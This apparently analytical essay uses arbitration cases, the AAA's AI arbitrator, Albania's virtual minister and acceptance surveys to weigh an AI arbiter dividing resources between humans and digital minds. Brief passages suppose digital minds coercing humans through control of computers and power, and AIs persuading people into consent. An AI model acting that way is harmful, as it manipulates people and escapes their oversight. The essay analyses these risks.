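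India and Pakistan divided the rivers of the Indus basin by treaty in 1960. India got the three eastern rivers, and Pakistan got most of the water in the three western ones, which India may use for certain purposes, including some hydropower. In 2013 a court of arbitration let India divert water from one western river to a power station, as long as it released at least nine cubic metres a second downstream. India took part in the case and built the station.

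In a later case about the design of two Indian power stations, India wanted a neutral expert to decide and denied that the treaty allowed a court of arbitration to sit at the same time. It refused to name its two arbitrators, so the court went ahead with five members instead of seven. In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India said it was holding the treaty "in abeyance". The court ruled in June that this did not end its authority, and in August that India must let the western rivers flow to Pakistan, except for the uses the treaty permits. India rejected both rulings and called the court illegal.

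India may have been wrong about the treaty, but its objection shows a problem with basing authority on consent. By default, the tribunal itself decides whether a party consented. An AI arbiter would likewise be judging its own authority if it ruled on whether digital minds had agreed to obey it.

Powerful countries sometimes accept awards they dislike. In 2014 a tribunal gave Bangladesh about 19,500 of the 25,600 square kilometres of sea it disputed with India, and India accepted the result. The two governments were on good terms at the time, and nobody lived in the disputed area. In these cases, compliance seems to have depended more on what the stronger side wanted from its neighbour than on the arbitrators' reasoning, but these are too few disputes to establish a rule.

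### When companies take states to arbitration

Investor–state arbitration awards are easier to enforce because they are for money. A government promises in a treaty to arbitrate with foreign investors who think it has treated them unfairly. An investor can accept this standing offer years later by filing a claim. The state therefore consents in advance to arbitrate disputes with companies it can't yet name, and usually has no right to bring a claim of its own.

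Tribunals can award enormous sums. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia lost its last appeal in the Dutch courts in 2025 and has not paid. In 2019 another tribunal ordered Pakistan to pay $5.8 billion over its refusal to license a copper and gold mine. That was almost as much as the $6 billion loan the IMF had approved for Pakistan the same month. Most awards are far smaller. According to UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, the average award to investors who won by the end of 2017 was $504 million, but the median was only $20 million.

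Whether states or investors win more often depends on which cases are counted. UNCTAD counted about 1,400 known cases by the end of 2024. States had won a little under two-fifths of the finished cases and investors a little over a quarter, while most of the rest were settled or ended without a decision. But states won many of their cases because the tribunal had no jurisdiction. In UNCTAD's earlier count of cases that reached a decision on the merits, investors won about 60%. Gus Van Harten and Pavel Malysheuski, in *Who Has Benefited Financially from Investment Treaty Arbitration?* (2016), found that companies with annual revenue above $10 billion won 71% of their cases at that stage, compared with 42% for all other investors. Large companies may choose stronger cases, but they can also afford better lawyers.

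Critics object that three private individuals, paid by the parties for each case, can punish a government for protecting its citizens. The tobacco company Philip Morris challenged Australia's plain packaging law and lost, but New Zealand's government waited for years before bringing in a similar law, partly to see what would happen to Australia's. Defenders reply that tribunals award money rather than strike down laws, and that states chose to sign the treaties. The New Zealand example suggests that the prospect of a large enough award can deter a government almost as effectively as a court order.

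Some states have withdrawn their consent. Bolivia, Ecuador, Venezuela and Honduras left the World Bank's arbitration centre between 2007 and 2024, though Ecuador later returned. Withdrawal often doesn't take full effect at once, because *sunset clauses* keep the old promise in force for existing investors. Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty in 2016, but existing investors keep their protection for twenty years. The oil company Rockhopper brought a claim in 2017 over Italy's ban on drilling near its coast, and won €190 million plus interest in 2022. A committee annulled that award in 2025 because one arbitrator had not disclosed past criminal proceedings against him.

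A sunset clause could protect digital minds' long projects in the same way, but it would also bind humans to the bargain even if it became absurd. Governments have found such commitments uncomfortable. Many signed investment treaties expecting to protect their own companies abroad, then turned against the treaties after foreign investors began suing them.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, has been working on reform since 2017. It adopted a code of conduct for arbitrators in 2023 and approved an advisory centre to help poorer states in 2024. Governments were still negotiating a permanent investment court and an appeals body in late 2025. A permanent court would remove the incentive for judges to please whoever might appoint them next, but investors would no longer choose any of the judges. An AI arbiter that handled every dispute between humans and digital minds would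 be more like that court than like a tribunal picked by the parties for one case.

### An AI that drafts awards

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a leading provider of private dispute resolution in the United States, launched an AI system that drafts awards in two-party construction disputes where the parties rely only on documents. According to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026), the AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards, and a case follows the AAA's ordinary procedure if either side declines to use it. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) reports that the AAA considers the system unsuitable for complex disputes or those with live witnesses.

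The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes a process in which the parties first submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and the parties can correct the summaries. The AI then analyses the main issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator comments on the analysis, revises the draft if necessary, and issues the final award.

The parties never see the AI's analysis or its draft, so they can't tell whether the human rewrote the award or merely signed it. That matters because people often defer to a computer's suggestion, as the radiologists did. According to Mondaq, the AI also selects the human arbitrator from the AAA's list. Letting an AI arbiter choose its own supervisor would be worrying if it had real power, even if here it only matches expertise and avoids conflicts of interest. Having the AI choose also means the parties can't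 choose who decides their case, which is one of the main attractions of arbitration.

Early demand was hard to judge. The AAA's chief executive, Bridget McCormack, said requests to use the system had flooded in, according to a January 2026 news report quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026). But Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) notes that the system had not produced an award by March, partly because both sides had to agree to use it. The AAA advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time, but doesn't say how many cases these figures are based on. There is little public evidence so far about how well the system decides real disputes.

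The AAA has also released a simulator that lets one party see how the system might rule on its case. This could help people trust the system, but it could also make consent harder to get, because if both sides can predict the award, the likely loser has no reason to agree. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that rivals should back a neutral way of settling factual questions before they know whose beliefs it will support. Humans and digital minds would likewise find it easier to accept an arbiter before either side could ask it what share that side would get.

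### Must an arbitrator be human?

In France and the Netherlands, only a natural person may arbitrate a domestic dispute. The UNCITRAL model law, which many countries have adopted, doesn't expressly exclude a machine as an arbitrator, though its drafters clearly had people in mind.

On 22 April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award whose reasoning relied on cases and legal writings that an AI had invented. The arbitrator had dismissed a care provider's claim for about 1.2 million Canadian dollars against the public health authority because it came too late. According to *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026), the court found that by relying on the invented sources he had "delegated part of his decision-making power". The court gave the parties 60 days to choose another arbitrator.

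The court reasoned that people who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a decision from that person. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains that the court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI, and that it might have let the award stand if the arbitrator had checked the sources. The court's reasoning about choice is less of an obstacle when both parties knowingly choose an AI, but the court had other concerns, such as hidden bias and public confidence.

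California has gone further with a law, signed on 30 September 2026, under which arbitrators "shall not delegate any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI from 1 January 2027. Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) says it is unclear whether the AAA's safeguards, including consent and human review, will satisfy legislators and courts. An earlier draft would have kept the AAA's system out of arbitration based in California, according to Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys* (2026). WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) points out that the final law doesn't settle where assistance ends and delegation begins. An arbitrator who reads an AI's draft carefully, agrees with it and signs it could plausibly be doing either.

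Federal law may limit such bans. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, which might include letting a machine decide. But Amy Schmitz, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that she doubts courts would enforce an award no human had signed (*Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, 2026). Another professor, David Horton, thinks federal law might override a complete state ban. A claimant's challenge accusing an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his case might have led to an early ruling on delegating decisions to AI, but a federal court dismissed it in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction.

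None of these laws would prevent a legislature from authorising an AI to arbitrate between humans and digital minds. But they suggest that lawmakers may not consider both parties' consent enough to let a machine decide.

### Who could consent for digital minds?

A party to an arbitration doesn't have to be a state. The SPLM/A wasn't a state when it signed the Abyei agreement, and investors aren't states either. Digital minds could therefore agree to arbitrate before they had votes or citizenship, if humans recognised somebody's authority to sign for them.

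The developer of the digital minds would be a poor choice to sign for them, because it would often profit if they received less. A human trustee, like a child's guardian, would have fewer conflicts of interest but might misjudge what the minds wanted. The minds could elect a representative, but that would bring back the problem of how many votes a thousand copies should have. Having each mind sign for itself would work for a dispute over one mind's wages, but not for an overall division, which a single refusal could block.

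Even between human communities, arbitration can go ahead without the agreement of everyone affected. The Sudanese government and the SPLM/A agreed to arbitrate over Abyei. The Misseriya and Ngok Dinka were not parties, even though the award was about their land. So arbitration between communities doesn't fully escape the objections to unelected power, because the question becomes whether the signatories, rather than the arbitrators, had the authority to decide for the people affected.

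Future copies raise another problem, because many of the minds living under an award might not have existed when their representative agreed to it. Bostrom and Shulman note that we hold people responsible for what their earlier selves did, and suggest that closely related AI instances might share rights and responsibilities in a similar way. That seems reasonable for a copy made the day after the agreement, but less convincing for one that has since lived a separate life for a hundred subjective years.

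### Can a being designed to agree consent?

A population of digital minds that agrees to anything could arise even if developers did not design one. If ten digital minds out of a thousand will work on any terms, employers can copy those ten until there are a million. Almost the whole population would then vote for terms that 99% of the original thousand would have refused. Bostrom and Shulman warn that demand for compliant workers could in this way create an enormous exploited underclass whose members gave informed consent.

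A rule that beings with designed preferences can never consent would prevent most digital minds from making any agreement, including good ones. Bostrom and Shulman don't think it is generally wrong to give an AI particular motivations, and evolution and upbringing shape what humans want too. The more serious problem is that the designer may be the other party to the bargain, or gain from it, since a contract would mean little if the buyer had chosen the seller's preferences.

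A partial test would be to offer the same minds much worse terms. If 98% accept an award of 40% of the energy and 97% also accept 1%, their agreement is almost no evidence about whether 40% is fair. If only 5% accept 1%, their agreement to 40% is better evidence, though a developer who knew about the test could train them to pass it.

Bostrom and Shulman also suggest letting earlier saved versions of a digital mind approve or veto later changes to it. An old version could then object if someone had altered the mind to make it agree. This would not protect a mind that had been compliant from the start. A minimum share that nobody can sign away would protect such minds better than consent.

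Humans would need protection as well. Bostrom and Shulman think powerful AIs might be able to persuade people easily, so digital minds, or a company that owned them, could talk people into consenting. They suggest limiting people's exposure to extreme persuasion and giving them AI guardians.

Both sides must also be satisfied with the arbiter itself. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the party less able to find hidden flaws design the system and the more able party inspect it. Humans would then build the arbiter and digital minds would inspect it. This reduces the risk of a trap that humans can't see, but it fails if humans can't build a capable enough arbiter without the digital minds' help.

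### Holding the stronger side to its word

A losing party is most likely to pay when someone else already holds the money. In 1981 Iran and the United States created a tribunal to settle claims that arose around Iran's revolution. Under the deal, $1 billion of Iranian money went into an account at a Dutch bank, and Iran promised to top it up whenever the balance fell below $500 million. Americans who won awards received their money from the account and didn't have to go to court to seize Iranian property. Iran stopped topping up the account properly in the early 1990s, and in 2000 the tribunal found that Iran had broken its promise. By then, most of the private American claimants with awards had been paid.

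Humans could place a similar deposit with a neutral party, which would give it to the digital minds if humans broke their promise. Like any barrier to cheating, the deposit would have to grow with the digital minds' share. It could be money or computers, but electricity would be harder to use because it is expensive to store in large amounts.

The Dutch bank was useful because the Netherlands was neither Iran nor the United States. Similarly, one country could hold a deposit for another country's digital minds and release it to them if their own country broke its promise. But if most humans everywhere turned against digital minds, the government holding the deposit might refuse to hand it over. Giving digital minds direct control of some computers and power stations would reduce their reliance on that government, but also give them a way to coerce humans if they later became the stronger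 side. Humans would then need their own deposit somewhere digital minds could not reach.

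## Do people accept rulings from experts and from AI?

Most courts and tribunals don't hold a deposit from the losing side, so they depend on losers complying even when nobody is about to force them. An AI arbiter that decided a million cases a year would also depend on this.

### Why losers comply

For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about their dealings with the police and courts, and 804 of them again a year later. People who thought the authorities deserved obedience reported breaking fewer laws. People's opinions of the authorities depended more on whether they had been treated fairly than on whether they had got what they wanted. Researchers call this fair treatment *procedural justice*, which includes a chance to give one's side of the story, a neutral decision-maker and respectful treatment. In *Legitimacy in the Age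 of Artificial Intelligence*, Engel (2026) still considers how people feel they are treated the most important reason they comply with almost any legal rule.

It is less clear that treating people better makes them comply. Someone who already trusts the police may both obey the law and remember a traffic stop as fair, even if the treatment did not cause the obedience. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017) that research had not yet shown that better treatment causes compliance. When police in Queensland followed a more respectful script at roadside breath tests, drivers thought better of them, but a similar trial in Scotland made drivers less satisfied.

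Other research suggests that Tyler underestimated how much people care about winning. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, found that a favourable outcome did far more than a fair procedure to make people accept a decision. Engel describes an experiment in which participants paid 30% of their earnings as a tax that went to organisations on a list. They would pay extra for a say in which organisations received the money, and paid more for more influence. But most of them expected other participants to vote for organisations they liked too, so they seem to have wanted influence mainly to get the result they preferred.

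James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira argue that a respected court has built up goodwill that helps it survive unpopular rulings. With Lori Spence, they tested this after the US Supreme Court ended the Florida recount, which settled the 2000 presidential election for George W. Bush. Their survey in early 2001, published as *The Supreme Court and the US Presidential Election of 2000* (2003), found little if any damage to the court's standing. People's loyalty to the court seemed to shape their opinion of the ruling more than the other way around.

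But *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) cites several later studies in which people who disliked a ruling saw the court as less legitimate. Gibson himself reported in *Losing Legitimacy* (2024) that the Supreme Court's standing fell substantially after it ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022.

A new AI arbiter would have no such reservoir, and its work would make one hard to build. A constitutional court rules on abortion one month and taxes the next, so the people it disappoints keep changing. An arbiter that divided energy between humans and digital minds would disappoint at least one of the same two groups every time.

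### Which decisions people would give to experts

In 2017 the political scientist Eri Bertsou surveyed 7,357 people in Germany, France, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Italy and Greece. She described two ways of making a policy and asked which they would prefer. Each description named who would design the policy, who would make the final decision and who would carry it out. Bertsou varied these at random to measure how much each affected people's choices.

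Having a committee of independent experts design the policy, instead of the national government, made people 9 percentage points more likely to choose that process. Having experts carry it out, instead of a cross-party committee of parliament, had an effect of the same size. It made no detectable difference whether experts or parliament took the final decision. People liked a referendum best for that decision, by about 5 points over parliament.

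The survey covered climate change, same-sex partnerships, immigration, security, and a group of economic questions about taxes, wages and pensions. On climate change, people preferred experts at every stage, including the final decision, by 7.5 points. On the other four issues, they showed no clear preference between experts and parliament for the final decision. Poles, however, preferred parliament to experts by 8 points overall.

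The result on taxes and pensions is the most relevant to dividing resources. It gives little support to Blinder's guess that voters would welcome more decisions by experts, but it doesn't show that they share Tucker's objection either. The average could also be near zero because supporters and opponents cancelled each other out.

Some support for experts may reflect dissatisfaction with politicians. Bertsou and Pastorella (2016) found in *Attitudes in established democracies show there is still a place* that people who want experts to decide tend to distrust representative institutions but believe in democracy. In the 2017 experiment, too, experts appealed to people with low or medium trust in politics. If their politicians improved, such people might stop wanting experts, or an AI, to decide.

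### AI that advises and AI that decides

An early experiment on AI was about dividing the European Union's annual budget. In April 2019, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich showed 572 members of a German online panel a chart of how the budget is divided. One group read that politicians had decided the budget, another that an AI system had decided it alone, and a third that an AI had suggested it and politicians had passed it. Everyone then rated statements such as "People like me could influence the decision-making process" and "I accept the decision" on a scale from 1 to 5.

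When the AI decided alone, participants rated public influence about 0.5 points lower than when politicians decided alone, and rated the fairness of the process and their acceptance of the decision each about 0.35 points lower. When politicians kept the final say, fairness and acceptance were about the same as for politicians alone, but ratings for influence were about 0.26 points lower. All three groups saw the same shares, so the difference came from who set them. The participants were volunteers, most with higher education, and they answered more than three years before ChatGPT appeared.

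Lünich and colleagues later asked 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines. Respondents again rated AI-assisted decisions slightly lower than purely human ones on citizens' input, with no detectable difference in their ratings of the fairness of the process or the quality of the results. Describing energy supply as a matter of national security didn't change this. The study came out in 2026, but the journal received it in January 2024, so it doesn't show how people feel about the newest systems.

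More recent surveys seem to show much greater enthusiasm. In 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, surveyed more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Its report, *How the World Lives with AI*, found that 58% trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than those representatives.

In a later round, 1,103 people in 69 countries were asked who should decide. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to make community decisions for them, and 8.4% wanted another human to, according to CIP. The most popular choice, at 49.7%, was having an AI help them understand the issues while deciding for themselves. For decisions about spending local taxes, 47.8% chose help from an AI and 28.0% chose help from a human.

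Participants also distinguished between applying rules and making them. A third would rather have an AI quickly apply existing rules than have a longer meeting in person, but only 13.5% would base new policy on common ground that an AI had identified. Even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence.

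These answers are consistent. In the same round, 36.6% thought AI could make better decisions than their representatives, so many people evidently believe this but don't want to hand the decision to AI. This is roughly Estlund's distinction between being right and being in charge. However, two-thirds of the participants were under 35 and all had reliable internet access, so the percentages don't represent the world's population.

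Support also depends on what people know. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), 45.4% of participants who had read only about human officials wanted government to delegate more tasks to AI. Reading about the benefits of AI in routine work raised trust in government, and reading about the risks of delegation lowered support for delegating. Voters would hear a lot about those risks before any legislature created an AI arbiter.

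### When people have something to lose

Survey respondents have no money at stake when they say they approve of an AI. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with real pay. The researchers hired 382 players of the video game Minecraft to make an iron pickaxe in three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, which paid nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents respectively.

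| Manager | Average pay per round | Workers' sense of fairness | Workers' motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | Baseline | Baseline |
| Human with advice from the first AI | 26 cents | No clear change | No clear change |
| First AI, based on rules that people had defined | 18 cents | No clear change | No clear change |
| Second AI, trained on people's ratings of gameplay videos | 11 cents | Lower | Lower |

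The first AI paid about 40% less than human managers, but workers thought it just as fair. Under human managers, people felt unfairly treated when they were rated below their own estimate of their skill, but they minded much less under this AI. Dong and colleagues suggest that people take a low rating from a machine less personally, and warn of "silent exploitation".

Each worker had one kind of manager, so those under the AI couldn't see what a human would have paid them. The workers were mostly young men, they couldn't talk to one another, and the job lasted about 40 minutes. People who lost 40% of their energy every year would have far more reason to compare their treatment and organise. The second AI's results suggest that tolerance has limits, though that AI differed from the first in how it judged people as well as how little it paid.

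*Ruled by Robots*, an experiment by Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan, is closer to arbitration. Participants earned money and then chose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute it between them. More than 60% chose the algorithm, but not because they feared human bias. Afterwards they rated the humans' decisions more favourably than the algorithm's.

According to the University of Portsmouth, where Luhan works, these ratings depended mainly on how much money people received and on their own ideas of fairness. People tolerated a division they disagreed with if it followed some recognised principle, but reacted very badly if it followed none. This is encouraging for an AI arbiter that can state its principle. But humans might not recognise equal shares for every mind as a fair principle if copying minds left humans with a tenth of the energy.

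AI might also help people accept decisions that someone else has made. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes an AI interviewer that collects people's personal experiences of a policy issue and a display that shows them alongside predicted support for the policy. In an experiment, all 181 participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used the display considered the decisions more legitimate and understood other people better. However, the decisions did not reduce participants' income.

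Real rulings by AI could provide better evidence, but the AI arbitrator for construction disputes is too new to show how losers react.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania seemed likely to test whether people accept rulings from AI. On 11 September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Diella had started in January as a virtual assistant on the government's website. Rama promised that it would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Bribery in public contracts is an obstacle to Albania joining the European Union.

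Diella is probably not legally a minister. The constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18, as Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* points out, and many people regard the appointment as symbolic. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and operating Diella, so a human is still accountable for it. According to ProPakistani's *Albania Appoints First-Ever AI “Minister” to Fight Corruption* (2025), Gazmend Bardhi, who leads the opposition Democrats in parliament, called the appointment unconstitutional, and legal experts thought Diella's official status would require further steps.

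When Rama presented Diella to parliament that month, opposition members banged on their desks and shouted until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. Some Albanians doubted that even a machine could stay free of corruption in Albania. The Greek news report *Ράμα*, from reporter.gr, quotes a prediction on social media that "even Diella will be corrupt in Albania".

Prosecutors have since accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders and taking bribes. By August 2026 they had charged the agency's director and deputy director but had not indicted anyone. Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Diella may be as incorruptible as Rama says, but the people who maintain it and control its data could still be corrupt. CIP found a similar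 distinction in public opinion, with 55% trusting AI chatbots but only about 34% trusting the companies that make them.

Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that the actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the avatar uses, sued the government in early 2026. Bisha says she never agreed to play a minister, and the government denies misusing her likeness.

There is no clear public sign that Diella has decided a tender. In August 2026 Rama was still saying that it would eventually help to monitor purchases and evaluate bids, and the government had not fully explained how. The economy minister has spoken of bringing AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, according to an undated government announcement, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton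 modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* describes a video message in November in which Diella acted as a spokesperson, presenting a new system of centralised purchasing. Rama has announced that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella.

So Albania's experience doesn't yet show whether companies would accept losing a contract because of an AI's decision. A useful test would compare how often losing bidders appeal against Diella's decisions and those of human officials in similar tenders, and how often the appeals succeed.

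### What acceptance can show

Acceptance matters in practice because an arbiter that most people reject will need force or will fail. Rejection can also be evidence against an arbiter's right to decide, if Estlund is right that reasonable objections count against that right. A survey can show which objections people have but not which are reasonable. A majority might, for example, reject a fair arbiter only because it protected a minority they disliked.

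Acceptance is weak evidence that a ruling is fair. The Minecraft workers were content with an AI that paid them much less than a human would have, and they might have objected if they had known. An arbiter could therefore publish the awards in similar claims so that losers could compare their own.

The surveys also leave out digital minds, one of the two sides in a division of energy. CIP found wide agreement with the argument that humans should make decisions because the decisions affect them, while the AI "is not affected at all". That argument would support giving digital minds a say, since the division would affect them as much as anyone.

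No survey measures what digital minds would accept. Today's chatbots would answer a questionnaire, but their answers might reflect their training more than any interests of their own. If digital minds existed and pollsters surveyed only humans, an arbiter could get high approval ratings by giving humans all the resources.
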